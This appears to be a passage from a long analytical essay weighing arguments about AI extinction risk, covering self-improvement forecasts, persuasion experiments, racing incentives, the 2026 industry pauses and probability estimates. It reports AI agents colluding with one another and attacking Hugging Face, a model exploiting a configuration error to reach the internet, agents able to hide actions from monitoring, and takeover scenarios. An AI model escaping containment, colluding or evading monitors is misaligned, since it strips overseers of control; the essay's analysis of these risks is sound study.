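The mathematical results that impressed Wang and others therefore come from a field that suits this kind of training. Some are also disputed. Gebru and Bender say that experts who examined the results announced in the summer found them less original than they had seemed. Mathematicians had not yet verified the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis when Wang built his argument on it, and even a correct proof would be weak evidence of how well the same system could run a factory or win a war.

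### Whether superintelligence is close

Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says flatly that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build a superintelligence. Kaplan says that nearly all processes of improvement eventually stop, which is a reason to doubt that AI could improve itself without limit. In his example, a programmer might cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but the browser can never deliver the page before someone asks for it.

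He is right that there must be a limit, but his example does not show where it is. The browser became a hundred times faster before it reached its limit. If AI research could advance as far before levelling off, the existence of a limit would not be very reassuring.

Whether AI improvement speeds up depends on how much each new system accelerates research and how much harder each advance is than the last. Suppose each system makes research 25 percent faster, so that work that would have taken ten months takes eight. If advances get no harder, each generation arrives sooner than the one before. If each advance is 25 percent harder than the last, each still takes ten months and progress stays steady.

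METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic measuring how fast the company was progressing, and Rodriguez summarises its November report in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. In August, Anthropic had said that its models had not reached the point of making two years of progress in one. METR's range is too wide to establish whether they have since reached that point.

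Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure, the most important part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs may explain much of the acceleration. The commentator Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could argue that the rate has hardly changed apart from one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. METR reported no sign of bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, so the public has little evidence on whether advances are becoming harder.

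Several forecasters nevertheless moved their predictions earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent, and reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. These forecasts depend heavily on how much weight one gives to progress on tasks that a program can score. Evidence from OpenAI and METR's newer tests suggests that AI's judgement lags behind, and choosing what to research requires a lot of judgement. But the success rate on real research tasks roughly doubled in seven months, so the gap is a poor reason to be confident that superintelligence is decades away.

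### Why intelligence might not bring power

Lee makes a different objection in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Understanding AI. He accepts that AI may well surpass people but denies that this would let it defeat them. This objection would matter even if the shortest forecasts were correct.

Lee begins with a tension in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that nobody, however clever, can predict in detail what AI training will produce. Yet they also guess that a superintelligence might need less than a week to master the language of DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Lee replies that living things, battles and elections are also too complex to predict by thought alone, so anyone who wants to control them has to run experiments, which are slow and often fail.

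He also thinks chess is a bad model of conflict. Both players see the whole board and start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill decides the game. An AI trying to seize power would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. The physicists who built the atomic bomb were cleverer than Roosevelt and Truman, but they did not take over the United States, because the bomb also required factories, money and an organisation that answered to the president.

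Finally, people would have help from other AI systems. A chess player can match a strong program by running a second copy and playing the moves it suggests. Lee expects rival companies to match each advance within months, so a rogue system would face people advised by an AI nearly as good.

The point about experiments is the strongest, since more thinking cannot make cells grow faster or let an attacker predict exactly how an army will respond. The example of the physicists is weaker, because they were a few thousand people who mostly shared their government's aim and depended on the government for everything they used. A company that had handed its laboratories, accounts and computer systems to thousands of AI agents would instead depend on the agents.

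The hope of help from other AI systems depends on those systems siding with their users and on no developer getting far ahead. OpenAI's agents sided with one another in July, though a competitor's model might have behaved differently. METR's report shows that Anthropic has unreleased models more capable than any available to the public, and if progress keeps accelerating, a lead of a few months will matter more than it did when Lee wrote.

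His argument also applies mainly to an AI that has to seize power. If people gradually hand power over to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the AI does not need to win a conflict.

### The contest with debate champions

An AI with few resources might compensate by persuading people to act on its behalf. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on how well AI persuades, with nearly 7,000 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

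The AI systems' human opponents included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

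The AI succeeded through the speed and length of its replies rather than superhuman social skill. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI replied almost instantly with nearly 300. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The number of factual claims in the conversation best predicted success. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

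The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

The study slightly weakens Lee's doubts about AI's influence over people. Participants were paid to sit through a conversation with a stranger, which most voters would not do. Moving someone's opinion of a policy by 13 points is also much easier than getting an engineer to disable a safety system. But an AI could hold millions of these conversations at once and repeat them as their effects wore off. The speed limit that removed its advantage existed only because the researchers imposed it.

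### Harm that requires no intelligence

The history of feeds shows that all three objections are irrelevant to many of the warnings. Facebook's software could not reason, and its owners still had to answer for its effects. Abram Shulsky makes this point in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, an American Purpose article written in the early days of GPT-4. He writes that the harms people blame on social media come from changes in how people deal with one another and have nothing to do with superintelligence. He expected chatbots to take those changes further by offering lonely people company without the difficulties of a real relationship.

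He predicted that the incentive to keep users talking would lead chatbots to avoid disagreeing with them. OpenAI's sycophantic update and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues later supported this prediction, at least in part. He also thought chatbots might repeat and exaggerate users' political opinions, but the evidence for that is weaker.

Arc Digital's *The Third Algorithm*, an essay from August 2025, groups ChatGPT with Google's search engine and Facebook's News Feed as software that changed society by changing how people get information. It predicts gradual improvement in language models rather than superintelligence, noting that search and feeds still do much what they did when they first became popular. That comparison now looks weak, since the best models' time horizon on METR's tasks rose from about 3 hours to 16 in the following nine months. But the essay also predicts social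 effects as large as those of search and feeds, or worse, and that prediction would hold even if progress had stopped that summer.

Saying that AI is not really intelligent does not answer a warning about loneliness, propaganda or dependence, because those harms do not require intelligence. An AI would have to be highly capable to outwit humanity, though, and the record of feeds, which are simple software, cannot show that such an AI is coming. Someone who puts the chance of such capability at 2 percent cannot put the chance of extinction by this route any higher, even if the record of feeds convinces them that the system would probably have a bad goal and that companies would probably react too late.

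Advocates who stress how primitive the software was therefore strengthen the case for a warning about social damage. They still need separate evidence, such as the results from METR and OpenAI, for the step from "simple systems did harm" to "capable systems could kill everyone".

### Incompetent systems in critical jobs

Nolan Higdon, a media scholar writing in Random Lengths News, proposes a third kind of danger. He thinks AI is "deeply stupid", and that the threat comes from letting it make decisions once made by people who understood them. Lawyers have already filed briefs that cite invented cases. Other examples in his article are less well supported, and he gives no source for several of the most serious.

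This kind of danger resembles the history of feeds more closely than a takeover does. In both cases, people give a limited system a task with wide reach because the system is cheap and usually works. Even a system that is right 99.9 percent of the time will make about ten mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 decisions a day. That error rate is tolerable for sorting holiday photographs but not for controlling a power grid. Most of METR's tasks carry no penalty for single mistakes, so a long time horizon is no evidence that a system is fit for such work.

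Higdon goes too far when he takes the OpenAI incident as proof that AI agents cannot follow basic instructions. The agents could explain what was wrong with their attack, so they did not simply fail to understand. A system that is excellent at tasks whose results a program can check but poor at judgement may be more dangerous than one that is bad at both, because people have more reason to put it in charge.

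Incompetent AI is still unlikely to cause extinction. A faulty warning system might start a nuclear war, but according to RAND's analysis, some people would survive. A system could cause extinction by mistake only if it kept making lethal mistakes wherever people lived, while the survivors did all they could to disconnect it.

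## Whether people still decide the outcome

Critics who say that people, not machines, will decide what happens may mean that people cause what AI does, that people can stop it, or that people will stop it. Showing that one of these is true does not establish the others. In 1935 government scientists in Queensland imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released the young to eat the beetles that were ruining the state's sugar cane. People caused the toads' spread across northern Australia, but nobody can now get rid of them. Facebook's managers, by contrast, could have edited their ranking formula at any time, but for years they left most of it alone.

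To rule out extinction, a critic therefore has to show that people will remain able to stop a dangerous AI and will do so in time. Much of the debate has instead addressed the easier question of who is to blame.

### Blame and control

In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Stuart Russell repeated his claim that feeds had learned to alter "the user's mind" (quoted in New Statesman, 2021), and used it to illustrate what could go wrong with far more capable machines. The computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the computational linguist Shalom Lappin replied that December in the *Guardian*, in *Scared about the threat of AI? It's the big tech giants that need reining in*. They argued that the record of feeds gave governments a reason to regulate technology companies, but did not show that machines threaten humanity.

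Russell agrees with more of this than the exchange suggests. According to World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, he thought it silly to blame corporations for maximising profit, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". Frances Haugen, who leaked the Facebook documents, also blames people. In *Age of the machines*, Jarvis (2022) quotes her as saying that Facebook never set out to favour extreme ideas but "made a whole bunch of individual choices for business reasons". So both sides accept that people caused the harm. Dubhashi and Lappin's remedy depends on governments acting in time, which they did not do with social-media feeds.

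In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), columnist Michael Hiltzik applies the same reasoning to that year's hacking incidents. He writes that OpenAI deliberately disabled safeguards that would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that other hacks seem to have happened because managers left AI systems running unattended. He quotes Melanie Mitchell, who wrote that "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

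They are right about the blame, but people can be to blame for something they no longer control, as when a boiler explodes because its owner skimped on the safety valve. Hiltzik overlooks this when he says the systems remain under their handlers' control. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, and it failed.

He also takes comfort from RAND's study of extinction, writing that all the threats it examined require human action. But one of the abilities RAND thought an AI would need was persuading people to help while hiding its purpose. If an AI tricked a chemist into making part of a weapon, that would involve human action, but the chemist would not be deciding whether humanity survives. Michael Vermeer of RAND, whom Hiltzik quotes, calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they rest on assumptions nobody can test. A confident prediction that people will stay in charge of systems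 that do not yet exist also rests on such assumptions.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a fuller case that people can keep control in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because businesses, laws and habits change more slowly than technology does. They argue that a system will have to work reliably on low-stakes tasks before anyone lets it run something important. A machine that took instructions as literally as Bostrom's paperclip-maker would fail at ordinary office work, so no one would let it run a power grid. They also describe ways to limit a system whatever its goals, such as monitoring, audits, automatic cut-offs and giving it only the access each job needs.

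They accept that competitors may cut corners, but deny that this is always profitable. Waymo, which has a good safety record, has outlasted two other makers of self-driving cars, Uber and Cruise, which both had serious accidents and later left the business. That example applies to products that fail in public and injure identifiable people, but it applies poorly to social-media feeds, because hardly anyone outside Facebook could see what its formula was doing, and the company prospered.

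In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the scope of their claim in a joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario describes people losing control of AI within a few years. Both groups agreed that if AI far more capable than today's arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems.

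The argument from slow adoption is strongest for hospitals and power stations and weakest for AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as it is trained. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. His position gives him an interest in that claim, but it concerns the companies where self-improvement would begin.

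### Competition between developers and between countries

Coxon blamed the race on each company's fear of being overtaken. How much that fear justifies racing depends partly on how dangerous the people in charge think the race is.

In a hypothetical case, two developers can each race or slow down. Each puts a value of 1 on being ahead, 0.95 on being level, 0.9 on being behind, and 0 on a catastrophe. If both slow down, the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent. The table shows the average value to one developer in two cases, one where a single racer is enough to raise that chance to 20 percent and one where a single racer raises it only to 5 percent.

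| What the developers do | Danger of 20% | Danger of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| It races, its rival slows down | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| It slows down, its rival races | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Both race | 0.76 | 0.90 |

If the danger is 20 percent, a developer does best to slow down when its rival does and to race when its rival races. Both would prefer to slow down, and each mainly needs good evidence that the other is doing so. If the danger is 5 percent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both then race and get 0.90, although they could have had 0.93, and an agreement to slow down would fail unless someone enforced it. The dividing line in this example is a danger of about 7 percent.

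The numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that a developer that slows down alone makes nobody safer. If slowing down alone cut the danger from 20 percent to 15, it would be worth doing even while the rival raced. Whether competition leads developers to race therefore depends on what they believe. A manager who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent has reason to seek an agreement, while one who thinks the danger is slight has reason to break it.

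Amodei extends the argument to countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In September he had written that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he also estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. By that estimate, if the United States alone slowed down by a year, it would use up its whole lead.

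Amodei proposes seeking coordination with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The restrictions might preserve the lead over China and so make it safer to slow down, but they also give China reason to suspect that any agreement is meant to keep it behind.

Companies that want to slow AI development together also face a legal obstacle, because a court might treat their agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* ("OpenAI and Anthropic propose slowing the development of AI").

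In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi objects that Anthropic helps create the pressure it describes. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi replies that a company that races to superintelligence in order to set an example prompts others to race too, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to make this worthwhile.

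### Delegation and the cost of switching off

Sam Altman said in a November interview that control could pass to AI by accident or by design (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). It could happen by accident if people kept the formal right to decide but lost the time or knowledge to use it.

Hiltzik's column gives an example, though he uses it to show that people are responsible. At the start of the Iran war, he writes, American forces bombed a primary school that AI had helped them identify as a target, killing as many as 180 people. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision, and that AI could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. If officers also checked targets faster, they would be less likely to notice that a target was a school. They would still be responsible for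 the strike, but their approval would do less to prevent a mistake.

AI companies also use AI for some of the work of containing AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its new defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. With this method, OpenAI's knowledge of how well it can contain its agents depends partly on how hard those agents try to escape.

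The more work depends on a system, the more it costs to switch it off. A manager who weighs expected costs will do so when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the system will do serious harm, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the cost of the shutdown. The manager therefore acts only if *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. Suppose the harm would cost $1 billion. If a shutdown costs $10 million, a suspicion of just over 1 percent is enough. If the whole company runs on the system and a shutdown costs $500 million, the manager waits until the harm is more likely than not.

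The threshold rises further if the manager counts only the harm to the company, as Facebook's managers had reason to do. For extinction, *H* would be so large that even a small *p* should justify almost any shutdown. But nobody measures *p* directly. A manager facing an expensive shutdown has a motive to believe *p* is close to zero, and a system that conceals its behaviour makes that easier to believe.

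### The pauses of 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, *Semafor* reported, and said it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This policy follows the same reasoning as the last two rows of the table.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to the statement, every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacked the technical and governance tools to do it together. People well placed to know were therefore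 saying that nobody could yet control the pace of the whole field, even if each company could control its own.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI showed that a company can stop parts of its work. It paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It examined each kind of work before letting it resume, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in August the company was still holding back its largest planned training runs, while smaller ones went ahead.

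In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same that day, according to *'We must slow the pace'* (Financial Express, 2026). This is some evidence for Amodei's race to the top, since a competitor copied a safety commitment almost at once.

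Later that month an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It commits them to internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

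OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several weaknesses in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers had not verified this.

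Zvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI released Astra 6.2 in late November. A company might shelve one version and release a later one because it used the delay to fix a fault, or because it felt it could not wait any longer. Outsiders would need the test results for both versions to tell which happened.

### Anthropic's delay and the proposed speed limits

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Smaller research projects continued. No incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them.

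Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts. But it accepts that the company delayed something, because its October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn.

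A six-week delay is a significant concession when competitors are only a few months apart, but it gives safety researchers little extra time. If Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as METR estimated, progress that would have taken two years now takes one, and researchers have one year less to prepare for it. Six weeks is less than an eighth of the year they lose.

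Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days at first and let a regulator extend the wait. If a company finished such a model every four months, the 14-day wait would be in force about an eighth of the time, and a 60- to 90-day wait between half and three-quarters of it. Even the longer wait would slow self-improvement much less than its length suggests, because the previous model could still do the research in the meantime and the company would lose only the new model's extra speed.

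A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text:

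perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i* before seeing it. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

Pachocki concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A more basic difficulty is that perplexity measures prediction, and developers add other abilities afterwards by training models on tasks and giving them tools. A company could therefore keep its models' perplexity above a legal limit and still make its agents more capable. The limit would be one more proxy objective, and its designers would have to watch for companies that met it while defeating its purpose.

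OpenAI did not explain what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, whereas Amodei wants public authorities to be able to block dangerous models. OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. In the example of the two developers, each needs to know this about the other before it can safely slow down. Embedded evaluators could provide that information, provided that competitors believe the evaluators' reports.

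### Reaction times compared with feeds

OpenAI stopped some of its work immediately after the July attack and resumed training within weeks of the September one. Facebook took more than two and a half years after its 2018 change to stop rewarding angry reactions. By this comparison, AI companies have reacted far faster than social-media companies did.

The harms differed, though, in how easy they were to see. The break-in at Hugging Face had a date, a victim who could complain and a trail of messages, while a teenager's gradual decline has none of these. The response was also slower when an AI product's fault was similarly hard to see. OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic model in days but took more than four months to replace the milder version. The pauses more closely resemble the emergency changes Meta made to its feed around the 2020 election, when managers saw a specific danger and could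 act at once. If people lose control of AI gradually, through many reasonable decisions to delegate, there may never be an incident that prompts a pause.

Legislators have also moved faster than they did with feeds, though they have done less than the warnings call for. In 2025, little more than two years after the one-sentence statement on extinction, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law gives no one power over the pace of development. In Congress, a bipartisan bill on AI safety had stalled by the autumn of 2026, according to The Contrarian. With feeds, 14 years passed between the first internal warnings and the first verdicts for harm to users. The same interval from the 2023 statement would end in 2037, a year after Hubinger's ten-year forecast ends.

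In his June essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. If he is right that they act slowly, stopping in time is mostly up to the companies. They have shown that they can stop, but each pause so far has been short, and the company that declared it also decided when to end it.

### Warnings as pressure and as excuses

People who warn of extinction mostly agree with their critics that human choices matter. Tristan Harris's call for early guardrails would be pointless if people could no longer affect the outcome. Amodei writes that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The two sides disagree about how the warnings affect those choices.

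The essay in The Contrarian argues that warnings of extinction give the people making them an excuse. It calls superintelligent AI an "accountability sink", Dan Davies's term for something that absorbs blame so that no person has to bear it. Companies could already blame the algorithm for spreading misinformation, and now they can blame the agents for attacking Hugging Face. The complaint predates the events of 2026. The *Observer* ran *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (Malik, 2024) under a headline accusing technology giants of inciting existential fears "to evade scrutiny". In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) sarcastically wishes there were someone who could do something about it.

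Landymore's joke works because Altman runs one of the companies setting the pace. But Altman can slow down only OpenAI, and the essay in The Contrarian ends up giving a reason why that might not be enough. It describes shareholder value as an artificial intelligence that people built and that has since "taken on quite a life of his own". If a system of incentives can escape its creators' control, we can hold executives responsible for their decisions and still doubt that any one of them could halt the race.

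Whether a warning serves as an excuse depends largely on what the speaker offers to do. Amodei's proposals would leave companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules, so he is not trying to blame the machines. Wang's warning included no offer to slow Meta down. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In February, the company withdrew an earlier, more specific promise to pause, and this one does not name any evidence that would trigger it.

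## How strong a warning the social-media record supports

Almost nobody comes to the history of social-media feeds without some idea of how likely AI is to cause extinction. The history can raise or lower that estimate, and Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that AI will cause human extinction, and the evidence is that companies gave feeds a poor objective and kept it for years after their own staff objected.

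If someone gives the claim a 5 percent probability, the odds are 1 to 19. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5 percent, while a ratio of 1.2 raises them to 1.2 to 19, or about 5.9 percent. The table shows other starting points.

| Estimate before considering feeds | After a ratio of 1.2 | After a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
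| 20% | 23% | 33% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the starting estimate matters more than the ratio. A sceptic who starts at 1 percent and accepts the higher ratio still ends up with a far lower estimate than someone who starts at 5 percent and ignores the evidence from social-media feeds.

### How large the ratio could be

Nobody can measure the ratio directly, but its plausible values are limited. The record of feeds is mostly evidence about whether people correct a dangerous system in time. Suppose the person who starts at 5 percent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that institutions will react too late to dangerous AI, and a 10 percent chance of extinction if they do. If the record raises the chance of a late reaction to 60 percent, the chance of extinction rises to 6 percent, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2.

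To reach a ratio of 2, the same person would have to become about 95 percent sure, from one industry's behaviour alone, that institutions will react too late. Someone who was already 90 percent sure can learn even less from social media, because complete certainty would give a ratio of only about 1.1.

The ratio is also lower because people picked social media as an example after it had gone badly. Spam filters, route planners and the software that spots stolen bank cards also pursue measurable goals, and they have done little comparable harm. Suppose there are 50 such kinds of software, and each has a 5 percent chance of doing serious harm that goes uncorrected for years. The chance of finding at least one bad case is then 92 percent. If each had a 20 percent chance, a bad case would be practically certain. Finding one bad case is therefore very weak evidence that the risk is 20 percent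 rather than 5 percent, with a ratio of less than 1.1. If someone had picked one kind of software at random and it had turned out as badly as feeds, the ratio would be 4.

Feeds are a better example than that calculation implies, because Google and Meta run some of the largest feeds and also develop advanced AI. Their past conduct is a better guide to what they will do next than a random company's would be.

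Society's survival lowers the ratio only slightly, because no feed could have killed everyone and both sides would have expected people to survive. The limits on the harm are stronger evidence. Experiments found small average effects, users could leave, and courts eventually acted, all of which is more likely if institutions cope. If Facebook's slowness counts as evidence, so does the fact that OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic model within five days.

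The strongest reason to raise the ratio is that Facebook's managers knew about the faults and still kept most of the formula. We should expect managers to leave a known fault in place more often in a world where firms generally fail to act on warnings, whereas a problem that nobody notices for years shows only that it was hard to see. But feeds are one example, picked partly because they went badly, so a ratio near 1.2 is easier to defend than one near 2.

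AI researchers have heard about Facebook's failings for years, and many will have taken them into account when estimating the danger from AI. Someone who starts with the researchers' average estimate and raises it because of social-media feeds therefore risks counting the same evidence twice.

### Multiplying the steps

The starting estimate of extinction risk has to come from outside the social-media record. One method is to break the path to extinction into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has five steps. If each has a 90 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 33 percent. To be 95 percent sure of the conclusion, someone would have to be about 99 percent sure of every step.

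The same arithmetic limits how much the social-media record can strengthen the warning. If each of the five steps starts at 80 percent and the record raises the last one to 90, the probability of all five rises from 33 to 37 percent.

One reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, who thinks AI is dangerous but considers their near-certainty unreasonable, reached a much lower figure this way:

| What has to happen | Reviewer's estimate |
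|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Training much like today's fails to make them safe | 30% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods also fail | 30% |
| No near-disaster leads people to shut the AI down | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |
| All five | 2.6% |

The reviewer expects smaller disasters before any successful takeover, and thinks people would probably respond by shutting the AI down. The total of about one in forty covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so the figure for extinction alone would be lower. The reviewer still finds those odds horrifying and wants far more work on prevention.

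Defenders of higher estimates reply that the steps are not independent. Multiplying the estimates is correct only if each one assumes that every earlier step has already gone wrong. The reviewer says these do, but it is hard to reason that way consistently. If ordinary training has failed to make a superintelligence safe, alignment is probably a hard problem, and better methods are more likely to fail too. An AI that has deceived its developers so far is also less likely to give itself away in a clumsy first attempt. Raising the third estimate to 60 percent and the fourth to 70 percent would raise the total from 2.6 to 9 percent.

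Their other reply is that several routes can lead to the same outcome, and a chain of steps gives the chance of only one route. The reviewer puts the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way at about 8 percent, which would bring the total to roughly 10 percent. The routes can also combine. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI in permanent control could have billions of years to carry out its plans, so it would not need its first method to work.

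People can manipulate the estimate in either direction. Someone who wants a low figure can keep dividing the argument into more steps. An 80 percent step split evenly in two should become two steps of about 89 percent, but if a person assigns 80 percent to each, their combined probability falls to 64 percent. Someone who wants a high figure can keep adding new routes to the outcome. The final number is no better than the guesses behind it, but the method is useful for finding which step two people disagree about.

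### What AI researchers say when asked

Surveys are another starting point. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, runs the largest series. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report its 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2,778 respondents had recently published in six leading journals and conferences, and made up 15 percent of the researchers contacted.

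Survey participants were asked how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some instead received a version in which the cause was people's inability to control AI, or one limited to the next 100 years.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10 percent. AI Impacts analysed answers from 1,580 people after removing those it had invited by mistake.

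| Survey and question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023: inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023: AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2024: AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. In 2024, 26 percent of respondents put the chance at 25 percent or more.

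The median for the general question doubled between the two surveys, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a modest share of respondents change their answers. The doubling is therefore poor evidence that researchers became twice as worried.

The second row should also make readers cautious. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the people asked the narrower question gave a median answer twice as high. Forecast dates also depend on wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but an even chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2098. The two dates should be close together, because jobs are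 made up of tasks.

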